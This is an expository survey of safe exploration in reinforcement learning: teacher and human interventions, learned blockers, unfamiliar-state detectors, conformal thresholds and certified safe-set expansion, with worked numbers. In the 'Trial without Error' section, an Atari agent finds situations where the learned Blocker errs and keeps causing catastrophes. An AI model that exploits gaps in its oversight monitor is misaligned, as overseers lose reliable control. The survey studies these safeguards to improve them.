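García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise their own algorithm for asking the teacher too late. The helicopter may already be about to crash when it crosses the threshold and the teacher takes over. In that case, no action can save it, and the teacher's advice "only postpones the inevitable".

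The agent can ask the teacher for help too late because the risk function depends only on the current state and does not predict where the next few actions will lead. For the same reason, PI-SRL explores as freely in a known state that is one bad action away from a crash as in any other known state. García and Fernández suggested in 2012 that the algorithm might need a way to detect such states.

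The teacher may also know as little about the new state as the agent does. PI-SRL requires a teacher that can demonstrate the task safely, but in unknown states it assumes only that the teacher's action is safer than a random one. An exploring agent is especially likely to reach states that a cautious teacher avoids. For example, a controller for gentle hovering may never have had to recover from a steep, fast descent.

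Asking a teacher also takes up the teacher's time. In the helicopter task, PI-SRL called on the teacher in about 667 of the 6,000 steps in an episode, or about 3.3 million times over 5,000 episodes. A person who needed one second for each request would be busy for more than 900 hours. García and Fernández therefore used automatic controllers as teachers. These can answer millions of requests, but someone must already have built one for the task.

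Other rules for asking can also waste the teacher's attention. In Clouse's 1997 ask-for-help method, the agent asks whenever its value estimates for the best and worst actions are close. In a maze, these estimates are close almost everywhere because a wrong turn adds only a few steps, so the agent asks even when it has already learned the route.

### Asking before the threshold

García and Fernández's remedy for late requests is to bring the teacher in gradually. In PR-SRL, the successor to PI-SRL, the risk function gives the probability that the teacher will act at this step:

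p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d/θ − 1) − 1))

Here d is the distance to the closest stored state, and k controls how steeply the probability rises. The last −1 shifts the whole curve towards the known states, so that the teacher comes in earlier. (The published equation has the opposite sign for this shift, which contradicts the paper's own description and results.)

When k is 6, the teacher has a 12% chance of acting at half the threshold distance, 73% at the threshold and 98% at one and a half times the threshold. The agent makes a new random draw at every step, so over ten steps at half the threshold distance, the teacher has about a 72% chance of acting at least once. In PI-SRL, the teacher would not act at all during those steps.

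A drawback of a gradual curve is that the agent sometimes experiments in an unknown state, which PI-SRL never did on purpose. With k at 12 and no shift, the agent did this in about 122 steps per episode. The shift cut this to about 47, but the teacher then took over in about 739 steps per episode where the state was known. García and Fernández accept the reward lost to this extra caution because experimenting in an unknown state can crash the helicopter.

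PR-SRL had no crashes in ten runs of 5,000 episodes with k at 1, 3 or 6. With k at 6, it performed about as well as PI-SRL at its best. With k at 12, the curve was nearly as steep as PI-SRL's step function, and crashes returned. The pattern was the same in a business simulator, where failure meant bankruptcy.

That is a strong result for a simulated helicopter, but nobody could have known beforehand that k = 6 would be safe and k = 12 would not. García and Fernández recommend starting at k = 1 and raising it only until the policy is good enough. They admit that this cannot guarantee learning without failures.

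The result also depended on a safe teacher. With a teacher that crashed occasionally, PR-SRL still learned a nearly optimal policy but no longer avoided every crash. With one that crashed constantly, it performed much worse. In both cases PR-SRL crashed less often than PI-SRL and less often than the teacher. Asking earlier therefore helps when the agent would otherwise ask too late, but it does little about a teacher who doesn't know what to do, and it uses more of the teacher's time.

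### A person who watches and blocks

If a teacher watches the agent and decides when to step in, the agent doesn't have to recognise unknown states. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

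This lasted 4.5 hours. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it screened the agent's actions for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. They adjusted it to err toward blocking harmless actions rather than allowing catastrophic ones.

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the experiments treated certain outcomes as catastrophes. In *Pong*, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in these two games, and the agents still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

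*Road Runner* was harder because any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe, and the character can die there in many different ways. The rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but deaths continued. The agent found situations in which the Blocker made mistakes.

The Blocker has the same problem as a policy copied from demonstrations, because its examples come only from states the agent reached early in training. Saunders and colleagues suggest more periods of human oversight as the agent changes, which takes more of the person's time.

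Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. After the period of human oversight, an agent could carry out catastrophic actions but lost a large number of points for each one. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain afterwards. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, they traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. Once the agent was avoiding the forbidden zone, it no longer experienced the penalty, so it forgot the penalty and had to re-enter the zone to relearn it. They therefore kept the Blocker permanently.

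A human watcher can also intervene too late. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that one action, such as moving the paddle up, can avert at the last moment. They point out that a lost point in *Pong* may result from an error made hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent such an error, a watcher must understand the game well enough to foresee its consequences. The method requires an environment slow enough for a person to react. Saunders and colleagues also calculated that their version would take years of human time for other Atari games.

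### Rescues in a planned order

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use a teacher that need not know how to do the task. They compare it to a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The parent first fits training wheels, later runs alongside to catch the child, and later still relies on knee pads.

In CISR, the teacher has a fixed set of interventions. Each consists of a *trigger region* and a rule for where to put the agent when it enters that region. The agent cannot reach an unsafe state during training if every unsafe state lies inside the trigger region and no single action from outside the region can lead to one, because the teacher always moves the agent first.

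Interventions can hold back learning if they never change. Turchetta and colleagues tested two interventions in a grid world with dangerous lakes, one that moved the agent back a single step and one that returned it to the start. Agents given only the single-step intervention learned to reach the goal but then stopped improving, because it let them recover from mistakes in a way that would not be possible later. Agents that were always returned to the start explored too little to find the goal. The best sequence began with the single-step intervention and then switched to returning agents to the start. The teacher found it by trying different sequences on 30 agents, one after another.

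They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft on rugged ground with one flat landing pad. Two funnel-shaped trigger regions, one narrow and one wide, kept the craft from coming down anywhere else or hitting the pad too hard.

| Intervention during training | Failures per agent during training | Successful landings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
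| Wide only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

The planned sequence reduced failures during training by a factor of more than 700 and lowered final performance very little. It also worked for agents with noisy sensors, which failed about 3 times each during training, compared with 1,652 times without a teacher. The remaining failures occurred because the interventions in this task did not fully meet the two conditions.

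The teacher protects agents only during training, however. Afterwards, agents trained with the planned sequence still failed in 10.5% of landings, compared with 7.9% for those trained without a teacher. CISR limits how often an agent may rely on rescue, which in theory makes its final policy safe if it finds one within the limit. Saunders and colleagues would presumably have left the interventions on after training. Turchetta and colleagues assume that this is impossible, because a safeguard that works outside training would normally be part of the agent already.

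CISR also needs designers who know roughly where the danger lies, because they have to draw the trigger regions. It protects an agent that knows nothing about a cliff if the designers know about it, but it cannot help with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Some rescues are also much easier in a simulator. The teacher moved the simulated spacecraft to a safe position and set its speed to zero, which nobody can do with a real spacecraft.

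### Teachers who are worse than their students

A teacher who steps in whenever the agent acts differently from how the teacher would will also block improvements. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. When the agent starts to overtake, the cautious teacher, who would stay behind, takes control. The agent therefore never overtakes, even when it would be safe.

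Their method, TS2C, lets the teacher take over only if the agent's action would be costly in the long run:

V(s) − E[Q(s, a)] > ε

V(s) is the return the teacher expects if it acts from now on. Q(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a and the teacher does everything afterwards. Subtracting the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent might choose from V(s) gives the expected loss from letting the agent act once. This loss is closely related to u in the bound for DAgger, which is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If overtaking gets the car to its destination sooner, the expected loss is small or negative and the agent may go ahead.

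Xue and colleagues proved that the agent and teacher together do at most a limited amount worse than the teacher alone:

J(pair) ≥ J(teacher) − (1 − β)ε / (1 − γ)

J is the expected return. β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how often the teacher intervenes, with more weight on steps where the teacher and agent disagree strongly. For example, with ε at 0.1, γ at 0.99 and β at 0.2, together they lose at most 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 8 points of return.

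For safety, they subtract η times the cost of harm from the reward and apply the same rule. The expected cost C during training then satisfies:

C(pair) ≤ C(teacher) + (1 − β)ε / (η(1 − γ)) + (J(pair) − J(teacher)) / η

With η at 10 and the other values as before, the middle term adds 0.8 to the permitted cost. If the pair earns 50 points more than the teacher, the last term adds another 5. The more the agent outperforms its teacher, the more harm the bound allows, because the rule lets reward make up for cost. A firm limit on harm would need a different kind of rule. A larger η tightens the bound but makes the teacher step in more readily, so the agent explores less.

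The bound also assumes the teacher's value estimates are correct. In practice, TS2C learns them from an initial period in which the teacher acts alone, with some random noise added to its actions to widen the range of states visited. The agents surpassed their imperfect teachers in simulated control tasks. But in states far from those visited in the initial period, the estimates are extrapolations, like those of other agents that start from a teacher's examples, and TS2C will allow a dangerous action if its value is overestimated.

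### Handing the watching to a program

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, argue that the human labour involved is too great for complex real tasks, and that existing methods often overlook that people may give the wrong safety signals. They propose two-way communication, in which the robot asks questions and explains what it is doing, so that people can spend their time where it matters. An unsure robot could hesitate visibly, for example. The paper reports no experiments, and the proposal assumes that the robot can tell when it is unsure.

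*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training real robots, describes several existing ways to get more out of each human intervention. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, lets a human supervisor decide when to take over. ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how novel and how risky the state is. RLIF gives the agent a negative reward when a person steps in, so the agent can learn from the person's concern even if the correction was clumsy. HIL-SERL stores human corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. But with most such systems, a person still has to watch the robot, judge when to act and supply the right action.

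*UniIntervene++* uses a second learning program, an intervention agent, to decide when to take control, which correction to make and when to hand control back. The agent learns on the real robot at the same time as the policy it supervises. A person can still override both.

An intervention agent could save the person a great deal of attention, but it may have no more experience than the policy in a state that is new to the robot. The person is then the last safeguard, and has to be watching at that moment to help.

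## Detecting that a state is unfamiliar

Asking a teacher for help or handing control to a cautious policy works only if the agent does it at the right moment. Both methods need a number that rises as the agent leaves the states it has learned about, and a threshold that triggers the request or handover. PI-SRL used the distance to the closest stored case. Researchers have tried many other measures, which fail in different ways.

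### Distance, counts and density

With stored states s₁, …, sₙ, PI-SRL's distance for a state s is

d(s) = minᵢ ‖s − sᵢ‖

Straight-line distance treats a metre of height and a radian of tilt as equally important unless someone rescales them. The *Mahalanobis distance* does the rescaling automatically:

(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the stored states and Σ describes how they spread and vary together. When the state is a single number, the score is the square of its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The score can fail badly if the data form separate clusters. If a robot has always driven past a pillar on the left or on the right, its mean position may be the pillar itself, which then gets a score of zero.

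When there are only a few possible states, an agent can count how often it has tried each action in each one. R-max does this, and treats a pair as known once its count n(s, a) is high enough. Counts also limit the error in an estimated probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With δ = 0.05, this is about 0.14 after 100 trials and 0.014 after 10,000. But a helicopter never returns to exactly the same speed and tilt, so nearly all its visit counts would be zero.

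*Kernel density estimation* is a smoothed form of counting. It places a small bump K, of width h, on each stored state and adds the bumps up:

p̂(s) = (1 / (n hᴰ)) Σᵢ K((s − sᵢ) / h)

An agent can estimate how densely it has visited each part of the state space by placing a small bump of probability on every state it has visited and averaging the bumps. This gives a density p̂(s), and the unfamiliarity score is −log p̂(s), which is high where there are few bumps. The method works poorly when describing a state takes many numbers. García and Fernández's helicopter needed twelve numbers to describe its state, and a bump that covers a tenth of the range of each covers only a trillionth of the whole space.

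### How a Gaussian process measures uncertainty

A *Gaussian process* predicts an unknown quantity in every state, such as a car's stopping distance, and gives a variance with each prediction. It starts from the assumption that the values in any group of states follow a joint normal distribution, with a *kernel* k(s, s′) as the covariance between two states. A common kernel is

k(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2ℓ²)

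which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

Once the agent has measured the quantity in some states, the standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution gives the variance that remains in a new state:

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

The vector k(s) contains the covariances between the new state and the measured ones, K is the matrix of covariances among the measured ones, I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. With one measurement and τ² = 0.01, the variance is about 0.01 at the measured state, 0.64 one length scale away, and almost exactly 1 three length scales away.

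Many methods that certify states as safe are based on this variance. Its reliability depends on the kernel, because a length scale that is too long makes the variance small even in states the agent knows nothing about. The variance also depends on where the agent took measurements but not on the values it measured, so a surprising result lowers it exactly as much as an expected one unless someone refits the kernel.

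### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Neural networks scale better to camera images and other large inputs, but an ordinary network gives a prediction without a variance. The usual remedy is an *ensemble*. Designers train M networks on the same task, starting each from different random weights and often giving each a different sample of the data. Their disagreement about the next state is

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖²

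where ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of network m and s̄ is the average prediction. Where data are plentiful, training pulls all the networks towards the same answer. Elsewhere they are free to differ. Disagreement is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

Suppose three networks predict a small car's stopping distance from its speed. All their data come from a dry floor at speeds up to 10 metres per second.

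| Situation | Predictions (m) | Disagreement | True distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, dry floor | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | 0.007 | 2.5 |
| 15 m/s, dry floor | 18, 24, 30 | 24 | 22.5 |
| 5 m/s, wet floor | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | 0.007 | 6.25 |

At 15 metres per second the networks are extrapolating, and they disagree thousands of times more than at the speeds they were trained on, so any sensible threshold would flag this state. On the wet floor, the networks receive the same input as on a dry floor and give the same answers. If a wall is four metres ahead, they agree that the car will stop in time, but it crashes. A hundred networks trained on a dry floor would agree just as closely, as simulators do when they all share an omission.

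Adding a camera might not help. If every training image shows a dry floor, a network can predict well without representing how shiny the floor is, and it may discard that information. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example involving a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change. The model's training data did not show a simulated car entering a forbidden area. For a car driving into that area, the model predicted a jump to a safe place, so a detector that checks only the predicted outcome would find nothing unusual.

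### Familiar states with new consequences

At high speed, the agent's input is new, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. On the wet floor, the input is familiar but the same action now leads to a different state, which they call *concept shift*. Distances, counts, densities and Gaussian-process variance all depend on where the agent has been, so on their own they can detect only covariate shift.

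In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether ensembles have the same weakness. In their simulation, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. Three networks shared one image encoder with fixed weights. Each network predicted the next step from three camera frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the planned action. Khan and Šiljak changed the simulation partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change.

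| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | not a physical change | × 1.13 |

The ensemble's members disagreed less on the slippery floor, even though the predictions were much worse there, and their disagreement rose most for the harmless change in lighting. The ensemble raised an alarm in only 2% of the slippery runs, using a threshold that raised one in 5% of unchanged runs.

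The camera frames contained evidence of the slippery floor, since a separate classifier could use the same three frames to tell slippery runs from normal ones, though far from perfectly. To test whether the networks used this evidence, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about the block's motion. The prediction error changed by a few percent at most. The networks had learned to ignore the block's motion because in training the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and action were nearly enough to predict what came next.

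Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. They suggest using networks that infer friction or weight from how objects have just responded. They studied only one task, and their ensemble had three members, trained for about a twentieth as long as the published model they copied. But that model also ignored the block's motion.

*UNIQ* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, describes ensemble disagreement as a reliable stand-in for epistemic uncertainty in regions without training data. *Position* (2026) argues the opposite, partly because a common entropy-based measure of disagreement is capped by the size of the ensemble. With five members, it cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.6, however strange the input. Measurements fall somewhere between these views. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement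 and error near the training data, but only 0.03 under random actions, which lead away from that data to where an exploring agent most needs the signal.

A different signal does react to changed consequences. The agent can compare its prediction with what actually happened:

e = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖

In Khan and Šiljak's test, this prediction error, measured on the encoded images, doubled on the slippery floor. But the error is available one step late, so the car can detect the wet floor only after it has started to slide. Detecting it then helps if the car brakes gently in an open space, but not if it is already close to the wall.

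### False alarms and misses

Whatever the signal, someone has to choose the threshold above which a state counts as unfamiliar. A threshold that is too low causes *false alarms* in states the agent could have handled, while one that is too high causes *misses*, in which the agent continues into danger.

Seo and colleagues measured both in a simulated car that had to stay within a lane. Their training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, so everything outside the lane was unfamiliar. They trained a safety monitor that treated high ensemble uncertainty as a failure, then raised and lowered the uncertainty threshold by 0.3. The last two columns show the results of applying their error rates to a hypothetical set of 9,900 safe states and 100 unsafe ones.

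| Threshold | Safe states flagged | Unsafe states missed | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 4% | 1,485 | 4 |
| As calibrated | 7% | 5% | 693 | 5 |
| 0.3 higher | 2% | 57% | 198 | 57 |

Lowering the threshold from its calibrated value prevents one miss but more than doubles the false alarms, while raising it removes 495 false alarms but adds 52 misses. A designer can measure this tradeoff only with a set of unsafe states to test on, which is missing when the danger is unknown.

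Even at the calibrated threshold, only 95 of the 788 alarms would be real, because unsafe states are rare in this example. A person who answers eight alarms to find one real problem will probably become less attentive. If the agent backs away at every alarm instead, it stops learning.

Many false alarms come from states that are unfamiliar but harmless. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to avoid these with FIPER, a method that needs two warnings before it predicts a failure. One comes from *random network distillation*, in which a network f learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network g on data from successful runs. The score is

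‖f(o) − g(o)‖

where o is the robot's observation. The score tends to be high for observations unlike those in the training data, because f has had no practice in matching g there. The other warning comes when the policy, asked repeatedly for its next movements, produces widely scattered answers. Both scores must stay high over a short period.

Römer and colleagues report that FIPER separates real failures from harmless novelty better than earlier methods. But because it requires two warnings, it can miss failures that one signal alone would catch. If each signal independently caught 90% of failures, the pair would catch only 81%. FIPER would also miss a failure if the policy produced consistent but wrong outputs in a new situation, because one of the warnings depends on the outputs being scattered.

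### How well detectors do in tests

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on simulated spacecraft landings flown by a trained policy. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then ran 20 other flights for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through. They set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the time steps after a fault began, and counted how many time steps in normal flights would also raise an alarm.

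With noisy sensors, the best detector had no false alarms. When the spacecraft responded abnormally only to its main engine, the best detector flagged 76% of normal steps, which is not much better than the 95% that a random alarm would flag. Larger changes were easier to detect. A detector based on prediction error flagged 17% of normal steps when every movement was 2.2 times as large as normal, and 70% when movements were 15% larger than normal.

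Some of the apparent success of detectors comes from how they are tested. Scores often drift upwards during a normal flight, so a higher score after a fault may only reflect the passage of time. Mittag and colleagues avoided this by comparing each score with one from the same moment in a matching normal flight. One detector's chance of ranking a faulty step above a normal one then fell from 90% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

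Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) also ran a larger comparison, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, with 15 detectors, six simulated environments and ten separately trained policies in each environment. They used four faults that they could produce in every environment: noisy sensors, missing sensor readings, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck motor.

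| Detector | Normal steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones | Average steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI, their new method | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM, based on prediction error | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Kernel density | 60.8% | 47.2 |

The two detectors that check predictions against what happened did best. ACTI measures how likely each transition is both forwards and backwards in time, and averages its scores over 20 steps. A simpler version that looks only forwards did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so the researchers recommend it. Averaging clearly improved accuracy, but for faults of medium severity it delayed the first alarm from about two steps to six.

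The delays in the table come from a different threshold, which flagged about 5% of normal steps, or about 50 false alarms in a normal run of 1,000 steps. An alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average to sound after a fault. The comparison is rough because real false alarms come in clusters, but it suggests that a delay of 27 steps shows little ability to detect faults.

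A stricter threshold can delay the alarm. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM raised an alarm only when its score exceeded the highest score from normal flights set aside for choosing the threshold. It was the best of the eight detectors at telling faulty steps from normal ones, but it took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained failure detectors only on successful runs, then tested them on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. The best detector for each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. A detector that scored 75% on both would miss one failure in four and interrupt one success in four.

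All these tests used policies that had finished learning. An exploring agent is a harder case because its behaviour keeps changing, so a detector fitted to its earlier normal runs may flag later improvements.

### Calibration

*UNIQ* notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task. A raw score of 0.3 may therefore signal an unfamiliar state for one robot but be ordinary for another. A model is *calibrated* if its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, so that, for example, its 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time.

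An average over all test states can hide how unreliable the intervals are in unfamiliar ones. Suppose 95% of test states are familiar, and the intervals contain the truth in 93% of those but in only 33% of the unfamiliar states. The intervals still contain the truth in 90% of all test states.

Proofs of safe exploration therefore require something much stronger. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call a model well calibrated if, with high probability, every state and action satisfies

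|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

Here f is the true next state apart from random noise, μ is the prediction, σ is the stated uncertainty and β is a safety factor. The proof that the agent stays within its safety budget depends on this condition. In the car example, σ is about 0.08 metres and the error on the wet floor is 3.75 metres, so β would have to be about 46. With a factor that large, the car would have to allow almost four metres of extra stopping distance on a dry floor as well.

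### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the detector and however its scores are distributed. The designer runs the agent n times in normal conditions, records one score for each run, and sorts the scores. To allow a false-alarm rate of α, the designer sets the threshold at the score in position

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest. With 99 runs and α at 0.05, this is the 95th score. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing above the threshold.

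This argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Seo and colleagues use one score per run because successive time steps resemble each other, so using one score per step would invalidate the argument.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that produced random scores would also satisfy it, with 5% false alarms and 95% of dangerous runs missed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to familiar data and does not show that the whole system avoids failure. Guaranteeing a miss rate would require a representative sample of dangerous unfamiliar states, but those states would no longer be unfamiliar to an agent that had the sample.

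Distribution shift weakens even the guarantee on false alarms. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper from outside robotics, gives a simple form of the loss. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between the old conditions and the new ones, a guarantee that held with probability 1 − α now holds with probability at least

1 − α − ρ

With α at 0.05 and ρ at 0.2, the guarantee falls from 95% to 75%. If conditions change completely, ρ is 1 and there is no guarantee. Xu and colleagues saw this with their towel-folding robot. They set the threshold using runs that began normally, then started the robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula on the table. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

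Exploration causes such shifts by itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every change of policy breaks exchangeability, because the new policy produces different runs. The paper deals with robots that move among people or vehicles they do not control, and it uses conformal prediction to decide how much distance to keep. When the policy changes from πⱼ to πⱼ₊₁, it increases this distance by

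M = β_T ‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖

where β_T limits how strongly the others react to a change in the robot's behaviour. If β_T is 2 metres per unit of policy change and the policy changes by 0.05, a robot that kept half a metre away must now keep 0.6 metres. The guarantee survives, but only if β_T is correct, and a large change of policy may require so much distance that the robot cannot move.

Another approach is to reweight the old runs, much as Dejavu does. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) warns that the necessary weights are hard to calculate when many numbers describe each state. Designers can also adjust the threshold during operation, making it stricter after each error and looser after a run without errors. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) explains that this method, called *adaptive conformal inference*, does not need exchangeability and can cope with unknown shifts. It controls the error rate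 over a long series of runs, so the agent has to survive its early errors for the threshold to adapt.

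## Expanding a region proved safe

Most of those detectors raise an alarm only after the agent has entered an unfamiliar state. Another family of methods keeps the agent out of a new state until there is evidence that the state is safe. The agent starts in a few states that its designers know to be safe and takes measurements there. It uses those measurements to work out how much worse each neighbouring state could be. If even the worst case is acceptable, the agent adds the neighbour to its safe set, goes there and measures again.

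### The certification rule

The agent needs a number r(s) that measures how safe each state is. For a rover, this might be the difference between the steepest slope it can climb and the slope in front of it. A state is safe if r(s) is at least some threshold h. The agent doesn't know r in advance, but it can take noisy measurements wherever it goes. It admits a new state s if its safe set contains a state s′ for which

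l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a lower bound on the true value at s′, after allowing for measurement error, and d is the distance between the two states. L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower bound on safety at the agent's position is 0.6, and L is 1 per metre. Safety can fall by at most 1 per metre, so the agent adds every state within 0.6 metres to the safe region. The table shows an agent repeating this step as it moves towards a hazard. The true safety value starts at 0.65 and falls by 0.4 per metre, reaching 0 after 1.625 metres. The lower bound is always 0.05 below the true value.

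| Position (m) | Lower bound | Farthest state admitted (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.31 |

The steps get shorter as the agent approaches the hazard, and the agent never passes 1.5 metres, where its lower bound reaches 0. The next 12.5 centimetres are also safe, but the agent would need more precise measurements to prove it.

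The rule is reliable only if the assumed constant is at least as large as the true one. If the true constant is 3, a state half a metre from one with a value of 0.6 may have a value as low as 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.9. An agent that assumes a constant of 1 calculates 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and wrongly admits the state. A constant that is too high is safe but may prevent the agent from exploring. With L set to 3, the first step in the table shrinks to 0.2 metres, so an agent that can only move in half-metre steps cannot leave its starting point.

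### Getting back

A state can pass this test even if the agent cannot leave it. The floor of a crater may be flat, for example, but a rover that drives down to it may be unable to climb out. The agent must therefore also be able to reach the new state and return from it through safe states.

The requirement that an agent be able to return goes back to Moldovan and Abbeel's work on policies that let it get home with a chosen probability. They proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their proof uses a map whose passages are open or closed depending on the unknown truth values in a logic puzzle, so that deciding whether there could be a way home amounts to solving the puzzle.

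They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Planning with average transition probabilities is simpler but can be badly wrong. In one of their grid worlds, the way back crosses an unseen square that is too high to climb in one of five equally likely cases, so the true chance of getting back is 80%. The square's height is fixed, so if it is too high on the first attempt, every later attempt will fail too. A planner that uses averages gives each attempt a separate 80% chance of success, so it calculates that an agent that keeps trying is certain to get back.

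Moldovan and Abbeel correct for this by subtracting a penalty for each uncertain move. The penalty adds up how far each transition probability is expected to fall short of its average, which here comes to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The estimated chance of return v then satisfies

v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The true failure probability is 20% and the estimate is 40%, so the method is too cautious by a factor of two, but it errs on the safe side.

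The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state under this pessimistic estimate. It then searches for the exploration policy that should reveal the most while keeping the estimated chance of return above the chosen level. Moldovan and Abbeel tested it on a height map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees. They measured how much it learned in 15,000 steps by how far the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map fell.

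| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover explored more effectively with a safety requirement than without one, because without one it soon got stuck in a crater. Relaxing the requirement from 98% to 70% improved exploration further, but few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing a Mars rover. With a requirement of 100%, the rover could not explore at all.

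The 98% applies to each new plan, not the whole journey. The rover made a new plan after every step, so the risk could build up, as it does over the delivery robot's many trips.

Moldovan and Abbeel argued against defining safety by a list of safe states. In their example, two policies pass through the same state, but one is 80% safe and the other is certain to end in a trap. Most later methods returned to sets of states because sets are much easier to compute, although Wendl and colleagues' algorithm SOOPER expands over policies. In the earlier of their two papers, Moldovan and Abbeel accept that a list can work when experts know the system well. Experienced helicopter pilots, for example, can specify the positions, speeds and angles from which the helicopter would land safely if someone shut down its controls.

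### From SafeOpt to SafeMDP

The Mars rover in that test could measure heights from a distance. An agent without such a sensor has to infer the safety of a new state from the states it has visited. In 2015, Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced an algorithm for this called SafeOpt, which searches for the best setting of a system without trying an unsafe one. It models the unknown safety function as a Gaussian process, uses the variance to set a lower bound on safety, and tries only settings where that bound is above the threshold. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a four-rotor drone.

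SafeOpt doesn't need a return condition, because someone tuning a controller can go from any setting to any other. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that SafeOpt can evaluate any input it has certified, whatever it evaluated before. But a rover has to drive to each new place and may have to cross something dangerous on the way.

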